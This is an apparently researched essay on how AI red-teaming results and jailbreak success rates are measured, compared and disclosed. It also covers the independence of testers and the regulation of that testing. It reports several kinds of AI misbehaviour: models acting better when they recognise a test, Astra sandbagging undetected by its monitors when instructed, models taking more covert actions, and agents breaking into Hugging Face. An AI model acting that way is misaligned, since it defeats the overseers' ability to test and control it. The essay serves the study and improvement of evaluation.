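A clean result can also mislead if a model behaves better in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly tell the two apart, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected before release. In a June 2026 measurement reported in Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks*, GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's conventional tests as tests 99.72 per cent of the time. It classified replayed conversations as tests 5.12 per cent of the time, close to the 5.38 per cent rate for real use.

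Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence suggests that it does, at least somewhat. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they removed passages about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such passages.

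Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, according to its system card, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic says its tests may therefore understate the risk in real use. But it also suggests that checking for a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, real attackers would trigger the same check, and the model would refuse them too.

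That second explanation is plausible for jailbreaks, because a real attacker's message may look much like a tester's. It is less reassuring about agents that misbehave during ordinary work. A staged chance to delete files or exceed permissions may look artificial, while a real one would arise during a routine task.

Developers can't solve this just by checking whether a model mentions being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than earlier models, which at least gives testers a warning. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform in a test and evade detection, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra would do the same without being told. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra may recognise tests without mentioning it, partly because it solves harder problems while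 writing far less, though this is speculation. Both are still reasons not to assume that a model was unaware of a test because it didn't mention one.

Extra trials won't expose a model that behaves well only in tests. An unsafe model that always recognised the test would pass as often as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 after 520 trials or 520,000. A positive control may not reveal the problem either, because the model with the planted flaw may not change its behaviour during tests.

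### What the bank can tell its regulator

The bank wants to report that each customer's transactions are safe from other customers. To let the regulator judge how much a clean result proves, the bank should report how often its testers find a flaw in that protection when one is known to exist, which version they tested, and what access and how much time they had. For tests with many trials, it should also report the number of trials and the number of failures, counted in the same unit. Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI developers found only one result with both numbers stated exactly.

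A developer with a clean pre-release result, as Anthropic had for Claude Fable 5, faces the same limits as the bank. OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after publication to add that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". More independent teams, a successful positive control or a larger budget would make a clean result more persuasive, but it would still show only that particular testers, with the access and budget they had, did not find a particular failure.

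## Can attack success rates be compared between models?

Before the bank renews the licence for its chatbot's model, it might want to know whether another developer's model is harder to attack. Developers' own figures won't answer this, because they come from different tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* looked at how four developers tested for prompt injection. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, including web browsing and coding. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in one, with attacks it already knew. Meta used a public set of 97 tasks, and VentureBeat found no published test of this kind for Google's Gemini 3 models.

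*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. The researchers use an example from medicine: survival rates of 65 per cent on a new drug and 40 per cent on an old one don't show that the new drug is better if the first figure covers two years and the second covers three. They think red-teamers often make this kind of mistake without noticing.

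### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate is useful mainly as an estimate of how often attacks like those tested would succeed in general. The quantity it estimates depends on the goals attacked, the attacker's conditions (such as access and resources), the criterion of success, and how the testers combine several attempts at the same goal. Two tests that differ in any of these measure different quantities, even on the same model.

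Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second is that each rate validly measures its quantity, so the requests must really be harmful and the judge must be able to recognise a successful attack.

Attack success rates can depend heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of complying with any of the bank's test requests on a single attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that it will refuse the same request ten times is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so at least one attempt will succeed about 65 per cent of the time. Testers could accurately report a success rate of either 10 or 65 per cent for the same model, depending on whether they count single attempts or requests that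 succeed at least once in ten attempts.

We can't convert a success rate per attempt into a success rate over several attempts without knowing how the successes are spread across requests. If attacks always succeeded on one request in ten and never on the others, the average would be 10 per cent, but ten attempts would do no better than one. Real results fall between this case and one in which every attempt has the same independent chance of success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent.

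Comparing one model's single-attempt rate with another's multi-attempt rate can also reverse their ranking. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent on one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is better on both measures, but comparing its 2.0 per cent with the older model's 0.5 per cent would make it look four times as vulnerable.

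### Asking the same thing fifty times

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published example of this mistake. An earlier study had compared two ways of attacking Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. For the attack with the higher rate, the researchers had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while for the other they had taken only one answer. If each attempt has even a 1 per cent chance of working, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98 per cent of the time, so the comparison is very weak evidence of which attack is better.

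The winning method varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. To test whether these settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 under 49 settings, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. Under nearly all the settings, single answers succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. When one success among the 49 answers was enough, the success rate rose as the settings became more random.

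More randomness had made many requests less likely to work but had given a small chance to others that previously had almost none, so the average chance hardly changed. With 49 attempts, though, an attacker gains more from a small chance on many requests than from a large chance on a few.

The researchers then sent 160 requests from another study to the smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set very high. They got at least one successful answer for 83 per cent of the requests. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 per cent on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak is effective should show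 that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

Attack success rates also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that single-message attacks succeeded 2.19 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates were 11.16 and 24.68 per cent. If the bank had seen only the single-message rates, it would have thought the models were about equally resistant.

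### When the judge is wrong

Even when two tests match in all these respects, comparing them can mislead if the measurement is poor. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in only one case. A model that helpfully answers such requests gets a high attack success rate.

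Judges' mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose the bank collects 1,000 answers from each of two models under attack. Model A gives 100 harmful answers and model B gives 140, so A is safer. But A often discusses dangerous topics at length without giving away anything useful, and the automated judge mistakes some of these answers for harmful ones. The judge catches 90 of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 90 of its 900 safe ones, for a published rate of 18 per cent. It catches 112 of B's harmful answers and wrongly flags only 17 safe ones, for a rate of 12.9 per cent, so the bank would wrongly choose B.

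Reporting the judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve this. In an example from the paper, two models both fail 50 per cent of the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. Yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge misses more successful attacks on one model and raises more false alarms on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a similar real case, in which researchers noticed that two of their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

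They recommend that testers publish the judge's error rates separately for each model. They don't ask this of red teams that only want examples of what can go wrong, because those teams don't need an attack success rate.

### The same attacks on four models

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same test on leading models from four developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A program can combine them into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

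To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on a further 24 requests, and if an attack passed again, they tried it on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
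|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200 |

Expertise greatly affected the success rate. Of the random attacks on Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46 per cent of the expert-guided attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one laboratory had tested Grok with random attacks and another had tested Gemini with expert-guided ones, Grok would have looked much safer, even though it was more vulnerable than Gemini to both kinds of attack.

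FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds Grok's two counts together to report 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks. The word "distinct" probably overstates their variety. Timm and colleagues themselves point out that ten working jailbreaks may be ten minor variations on one technique, and they correct for this in one of their cost estimates.

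They also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced a similar number or more on Grok 4.5, and random search found more on it overall. A single average would have hidden the improvement in biology.

The test nearly meets the condition of conceptual coherence, because all four models faced the same attacks, requests and threshold. The press release's phrase "identical conditions" is slightly too strong. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol began the test with less reasoning time than the other two, which Timm and colleagues say usually makes a model easier to jailbreak. Nobody found a universal jailbreak on either model despite this disadvantage, which makes the gap more convincing. Gemini also had a much lower limit on answer length, but this cut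 off fewer than one answer in a thousand.

The measurement is less reliable. FAR.AI had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer in three ways and checked the results against its own red-teamers' verdicts on 600 answers. The automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the safe answers and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. It missed about the same share on Gemini 3.1 Pro as on Grok 4.3, so uneven judging probably doesn't explain why Grok did worse. The sampled answers from Claude and GPT models contained no real jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

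Such a high miss rate makes the 75 per cent threshold much stricter than it looks. If the judge misses 23.6 per cent of successes, an attack that works on 95 per cent of requests will score about 73 per cent and won't count. The miss rate was highest in biology, where the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, though in a small sample. At that rate, even an attack that worked every time would score about 67 per cent on average. Attacks could still pass, as the ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show, but finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it seems. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some jailbreaks. They also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

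The biggest omission was adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI deliberately excluded because searching for a weakness in each model takes many more queries. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to a fixed set of mostly public techniques and can't show which of the two models is stronger.

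That repertoire suits FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to prevent known or easily discovered combinations of these techniques from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that meets the standard can still be insecure, but if it fails, its developer hasn't put in place defences that competitors already use. That is a serious criticism, and a fixed test can support it.

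### Putting a price on finding nothing

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, so it used the rule of three to estimate the minimum cost of finding one. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreaks, the upper bound on their rate in the pool is about three in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try at least 333 attacks on average. If each attack cost $40 to test, the average total would be at least $13,300. FAR.AI's formula follows this reasoning but also accounts for dropping weak attacks early.

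This is a bound on the average, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try for $40. It also applies only to someone who picks attacks at random from FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker who adapts to the model, or who uses a technique outside the toolkit, might pay far less.

FAR.AI also gives the $14,200 figure for biology on Grok 4.5, which is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. At $58 each, 63 jailbreaks imply that random search on Grok cost a total of about $3,700. If a fifth of that was spent on biology, dividing that fifth by three gives a bound of less than $250. FAR.AI seems to have used one ceiling for every case in which it found nothing. If so, the figure is a rough guide to the scale of the search and shouldn't be read as a price for any particular model.

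### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan, the company behind the agent contests, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on its safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the test items and keep them private so that developers can't train on them, and the company's public contests supply attacks.

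Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time, iAfrica reported. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. For safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, the tracker measures the chance that a single attempt will succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates were 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological ones, while Gemini 4 Neon's were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. According to iAfrica, these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the single-attempt figures will understate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

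Within one benchmark, Gray Swan gives every model the same number of attempts, as conceptual coherence requires. Comparing rates from different tests takes more care. In the company's November contest, 11.4 per cent of attempts against Nemotron succeeded, far below 94.3 per cent. Most of that difference could come from how successes were counted, because 15 independent attempts at 11.4 per cent would succeed at least once about 84 per cent of the time. The attacks were also different.

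Comparisons between open and closed models also need care, because a company that hosts its own model can surround it with filters, while Nvidia lets anyone download Nemotron and run it without further protection. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says that a business hosting an open model wants to know how safe the model is by default. That is reasonable to measure, but a poor score may reflect missing filters as well as poor training.

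Validity is harder for outsiders to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found some harmless. Keeping test items private protects them from developers, but it also prevents anyone else from making this kind of check. A low success rate can also come from excessive refusal, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a misuse test. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a separate leaderboard, includes legitimate requests for this reason, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) explains.

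Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. But it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, and it credits Meta on another, which measures how often agents cheat at tasks. The tracker also lists a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be evaluating some of its own work. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as Gray Swan's clients.

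Nvidia's very poor result on prompt injection suggests that helping with the benchmarks didn't get it a good score. But Gray Swan (2026) says leading developers use its benchmarks in their own testing before release. A developer that has practised against Gray Swan's style of attack may do better on the tracker than it would against unfamiliar attacks, even if it has never seen the private items. FAR.AI's test has a similar weakness, because most of its techniques are public and developers can study them.

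### Is cost a better measure?

FAR.AI prefers to express robustness as a price. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it objects that developers usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure. A price also handles repeated attempts better than a success rate does, because ten attempts cost ten times as much as one. A tester therefore can't make a model look weaker just by trying more often. A regulator can ask whether a lone criminal could afford $58 or $14,200, but a 6.3 per cent success rate is hard to interpret.

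But a price depends on the same choices of goals, conditions and success criterion, and also on which costs are counted. FAR.AI's estimates include what the developer charges for each query. If two models were equally easy to jailbreak and one cost ten times as much to use, the more expensive one would appear ten times as secure. The estimates leave out the attacker's time, the cost of building the toolkit, and the risk that the developer closes the attacker's account. They also don't apply to later attackers, who may get a copy of a working jailbreak for free.

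The results also depend on how the cost is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement gives cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find and confirm just one, with a correction for near-duplicates. On that estimate, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which they broke the model. Their estimates fall when they require a jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests, partly because confirming it then takes fewer samples, though an attacker would not normally expect to pay less for a more reliable jailbreak. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

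Some testers measure time instead. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He calls time a "pretty rough metric". The time needed depends heavily on who is attacking, but it includes the human effort that FAR.AI's prices leave out, and it doesn't change when a developer raises its fees.

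Cost is the better measure for attackers who can keep trying, such as someone who wants help making a weapon. It would be more useful if testers reported the number of queries and the hours of skilled work separately from the money spent. For the bank, whose swindler may get only one or two chances, the success rate on the first few attempts matters more. The bank should ask both suppliers for that rate, measured on the same planted messages, and for the judge's errors on each model.

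## How independent are the red teams?

The bank's outside firm was independent in that its testers didn't work for the bank. But the bank chose the firm, paid it, gave it two days for testing, and helped decide what would count as a failure. If the testers had found a serious flaw, their contract might have kept them from telling anyone else, and the bank could have launched the chatbot anyway.

A red team's independence depends on who selects and pays the testers, how much access and time they get, who defines a successful attack, who may publish the results, and who can delay a release. We can check each of these separately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses similar criteria to assess outside testers' independence, covering their affiliation, methods, access and freedom to publish, but not power over release.

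The table shows the usual position of six kinds of tester, though individual contracts differ.

| Testers | Who selects and pays | Access and time | Who defines success | Who may publish | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house teams | The developer | Fullest access, throughout development | The developer | The developer | Can advise, but executives decide |
| Paid contractors | The developer | Early versions, often for a few weeks | The developer, or both by agreement | The developer, or the tester after review | None |
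| Invited non-profits | The developer invites them; some refuse payment | From a few weeks to employee-level access | Mostly the tester | Some need permission, others don't | None |
| Government institutes | The developer agrees to the test; taxpayers pay | Early versions, sometimes with details of the safeguards | Mostly the institute | The institute, often after review | None under voluntary agreements |
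| Bounty hunters | The developer admits them and pays for successes | A set target, sometimes for a set period | The developer | Usually nobody without the developer's consent | None |
| Uninvited researchers | Themselves or their funders | Whatever customers get | Themselves | Themselves, at some legal risk | None |

Even in-house teams have little formal power over a release. According to the institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement.

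In-house testers do have an advantage in expertise. Kennedy and colleagues say that most people who can red-team at scale work for AI laboratories. But they also relay the criticism that in-house tests are not "sufficiently blinded", so testers may know what result their employer hopes for. Developers have some influence over public exercises too. At the CAMLIS conference, volunteers attacked office software from companies that had applied to take part. Kennedy and colleagues don't name the US government body that helped to organise the exercise.

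### What invited testers get

In spring 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about outside testing of their leading models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI offered some testers a version of GPT-5.5 without refusal training or filters, and let them read the model's written reasoning if they needed to. Google DeepMind turned off the filters relevant to each tester's field.

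Both companies generally capped the number of queries, though at higher levels than for ordinary customers. A cap may not hinder an expert who holds a few dozen careful conversations, but it could rule out a large search for rare failures, such as that of Angell and colleagues, who collected over three million answers from a single model.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It told the institute it had no financial ties to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, or to the British and American government institutes. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind say that payment never depends on what the testers conclude. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. Refusing payment doesn't entirely remove that pressure, because an unpaid tester also needs the company's permission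 to test the next model.

Publication is more restricted than access. Outsiders need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before GPT-5.5's release, but they can test the released model and publish what they find without asking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over how their own documents describe outsiders' findings. Anthropic let the UK institute publish its findings on Claude Opus 4.7 independently, but only after a review in which the company could redact material.

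The timing of a test can also limit its value. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company, while Meta said that outside testing of its Muse Spark model finished before such use. Late testing can still protect customers, but it can't prevent harm a model does while only employees are using it. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were running internally.

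### Reporting a jailbreak without an invitation

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who find a jailbreak on their own often have no safe way to tell the developer.

Both writers are themselves involved in testing. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for governments and for OpenAI and other developers, and he sits on METR's board. They would probably benefit from the open, paid reporting channels they propose. But Gleave is criticising companies that FAR.AI works with, and readers can check much of the evidence against the companies' published terms.

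Bug bounties are the main formal channel for outside testers. Anthropic runs a private programme that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose universal jailbreak got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions. It could also choose to pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Applicants to either programme need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

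These agreements cover more than the details of an attack. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. This uncertainty matters because attacks often transfer between models, as the Gray Swan contests showed.

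Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the severity of submissions themselves, often using secret rubrics. One company may treat a flaw as an emergency while another barely reacts to it. A developer that wants to say its model withstood outside red-teaming has an incentive to reject a successful submission. The person who submitted it can't appeal to anyone independent or publish the evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't give figures for how often developers reject valid reports, so the extent of the problem is unknown. Even so, if outsiders can't see the grading criteria, a bounty hunter's failure to win is poor evidence that a model is safe.

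Researchers have even fewer options at Google, Meta and xAI, which exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes, although Google pays up to $20,000 for some other AI flaws and Meta up to $30,000. xAI tells people to email reports about its models' behaviour. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025, with screenshots suggesting that a universal jailbreak had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He had no way to know whether anyone had read his report, though engineers could have fixed the flaw without writing back.

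### Why developers want secrecy

The best reason for confidentiality is that publishing a working jailbreak before a fix would help people misuse the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements continue after the fix, when secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation. They would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential indefinitely, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or had reasonable time to do so.

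Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bounties. It says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found they could use them to flag a bad answer but not to explain the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right, since blocking a known class of attack is much easier than making a model secure against attacks nobody has tried.

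Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also leads companies to ignore jailbreak reports, because a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. They cite OpenAI's since-retracted support for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm. That support suggests OpenAI was worried about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

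Anthropic has shown that a more open channel is possible. Anyone can report jailbreaks that get cybersecurity help from Claude Fable 5, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they can warn other companies and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which had forced Anthropic to suspend the model days after its launch. That is plausible, but computer security also has a long tradition of disclosure, and a company can patch software after learning of a flaw. There is no similar fix for a published weapon recipe, so some extra secrecy about biological and chemical jailbreaks is reasonable.

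### Safe harbour and coordinated disclosure

Testing a model for harmful answers can break a developer's usage rules, even if the tester only wants to report those answers. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Some companies promise this for conventional security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the promise may not cover jailbreaks if a company's programme excludes them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call for stronger protections for researchers and shared systems for reporting flaws.

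A developer's promise can't remove every legal risk for testers. In some countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime whatever the person's intentions, so a tester who saves one as evidence may risk prosecution. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one gave guidance on this material.

They also found that three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. The nine systems that allowed disclosure include OpenAI's and Anthropic's security forms, which suggests that a company's terms for conventional security flaws can be looser than its terms for jailbreaks. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed.

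FLARE-AI is a free tool for reporting AI flaws, and its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Users answer a few questions to classify a flaw, then see only the further questions that apply. They can keep the finished report or send it to several organisations at once. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

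This would spare a researcher from negotiating separately with every developer. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes the tool as a demonstration, with only a few organisations receiving reports. The tool also can't make a company fix anything, and it can't release a researcher from an agreement they have already signed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to grade reports against a common standard, set a deadline for fixes and publish statistics on how long each company takes. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a similar proposal for a public clearing house. Somebody would have to pay staff to sort the reports, and a permanent channel open to everyone would probably attract even more weak reports than DEF CON 2024 did.

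### What a C+ measures

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai an F. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, and the grades are averages from a panel of outside experts who each chose how to weight six indicators.

Only half of the indicators concern outsiders: their testing before release, bug bounties, and independent review of the developer's own tests. The others cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to bring those capabilities out, and controlled trials of whether a model helps people do harm. The C+ therefore covers all of a company's risk assessment, and a company could earn it with good internal tests and few outside ones.

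Barton-Cooper and Gleave take the C+ to mean "little external input", but that phrase comes from the institute's general description of a C and isn't a finding about each company. In the same index, the institute praises OpenAI's "strong external testing". The index is also inconsistent about Meta. The institute credits the company with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the index's evidence sheet lists bounties only for privacy and security.

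The evidence on independent review is more worrying than the grades. An outside tester attacks a model, while an outside reviewer checks whether the developer ran its own tests properly and drew the right conclusions. In the bank's case, a reviewer would notice that the 1 per cent success rate came from old attacks. The institute found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies' leading models. But it relies on what companies disclose, so it could have missed reviews they kept private.

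### What government institutes can do

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their main advantage over contractors is that taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on developers for income.

They also get information that the public doesn't. Anthropic gave the UK institute an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.7 with its full written reasoning, so that testers could look for signs that it would act against its developer's intentions. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its internal policy on biological content. Testers can test a safeguard much more thoroughly when they know how it works.

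The voluntary agreements don't let either institute demand access to a model, insist on more time, or delay a release. Public funding doesn't guarantee publication either. OpenAI says that some evaluators, including the two institutes in some of their work, prefer to keep their full findings private. There may be good security reasons, but the public then has to take the result on trust, much as it does with an in-house test.

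Governments can have powers over a release beyond those in testing agreements. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5, which CAISI could not have done under any testing agreement.

### What laws and pledges require

| Rule or pledge | Outside testing | Publication | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires adversarial testing, but not by outsiders | Doesn't require test results | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
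| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, with exceptions | A summary in some cases | None for testers |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Summary of risk assessments and of outsiders' involvement | None for testers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not required | As in California | None for testers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly outside audit from 2028, but no outside red-teaming | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | None for auditors |
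| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to embed evaluators | Yes, on the companies' terms | Varies by evaluator | None announced for evaluators |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside audit or evaluation of safeguards | Auditors report to a board committee | None for auditors |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but their own staff can do it. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice asks for qualified independent evaluators. Under the code, companies should give these evaluators enough time and resources, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies also shouldn't store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission.

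Companies that sign the code don't need outside evaluators if they have shown that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company might try to use the first exception by arguing, as Anthropic did about Claude Opus 5, that its model is no more capable than one it has already assessed. How much outside testing the code leads to will depend on how strictly the EU's regulators read these exceptions.

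The three American state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so, though this might embarrass it.

Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These are much stronger guarantees than most red teams have. But the audit checks whether a developer has met its obligations under its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass even if no outsider had tried to attack its model.

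President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to see that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a test that suit it.

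### Putting outsiders inside

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's early choices show how much the meaning of "independent" can vary even within one company.

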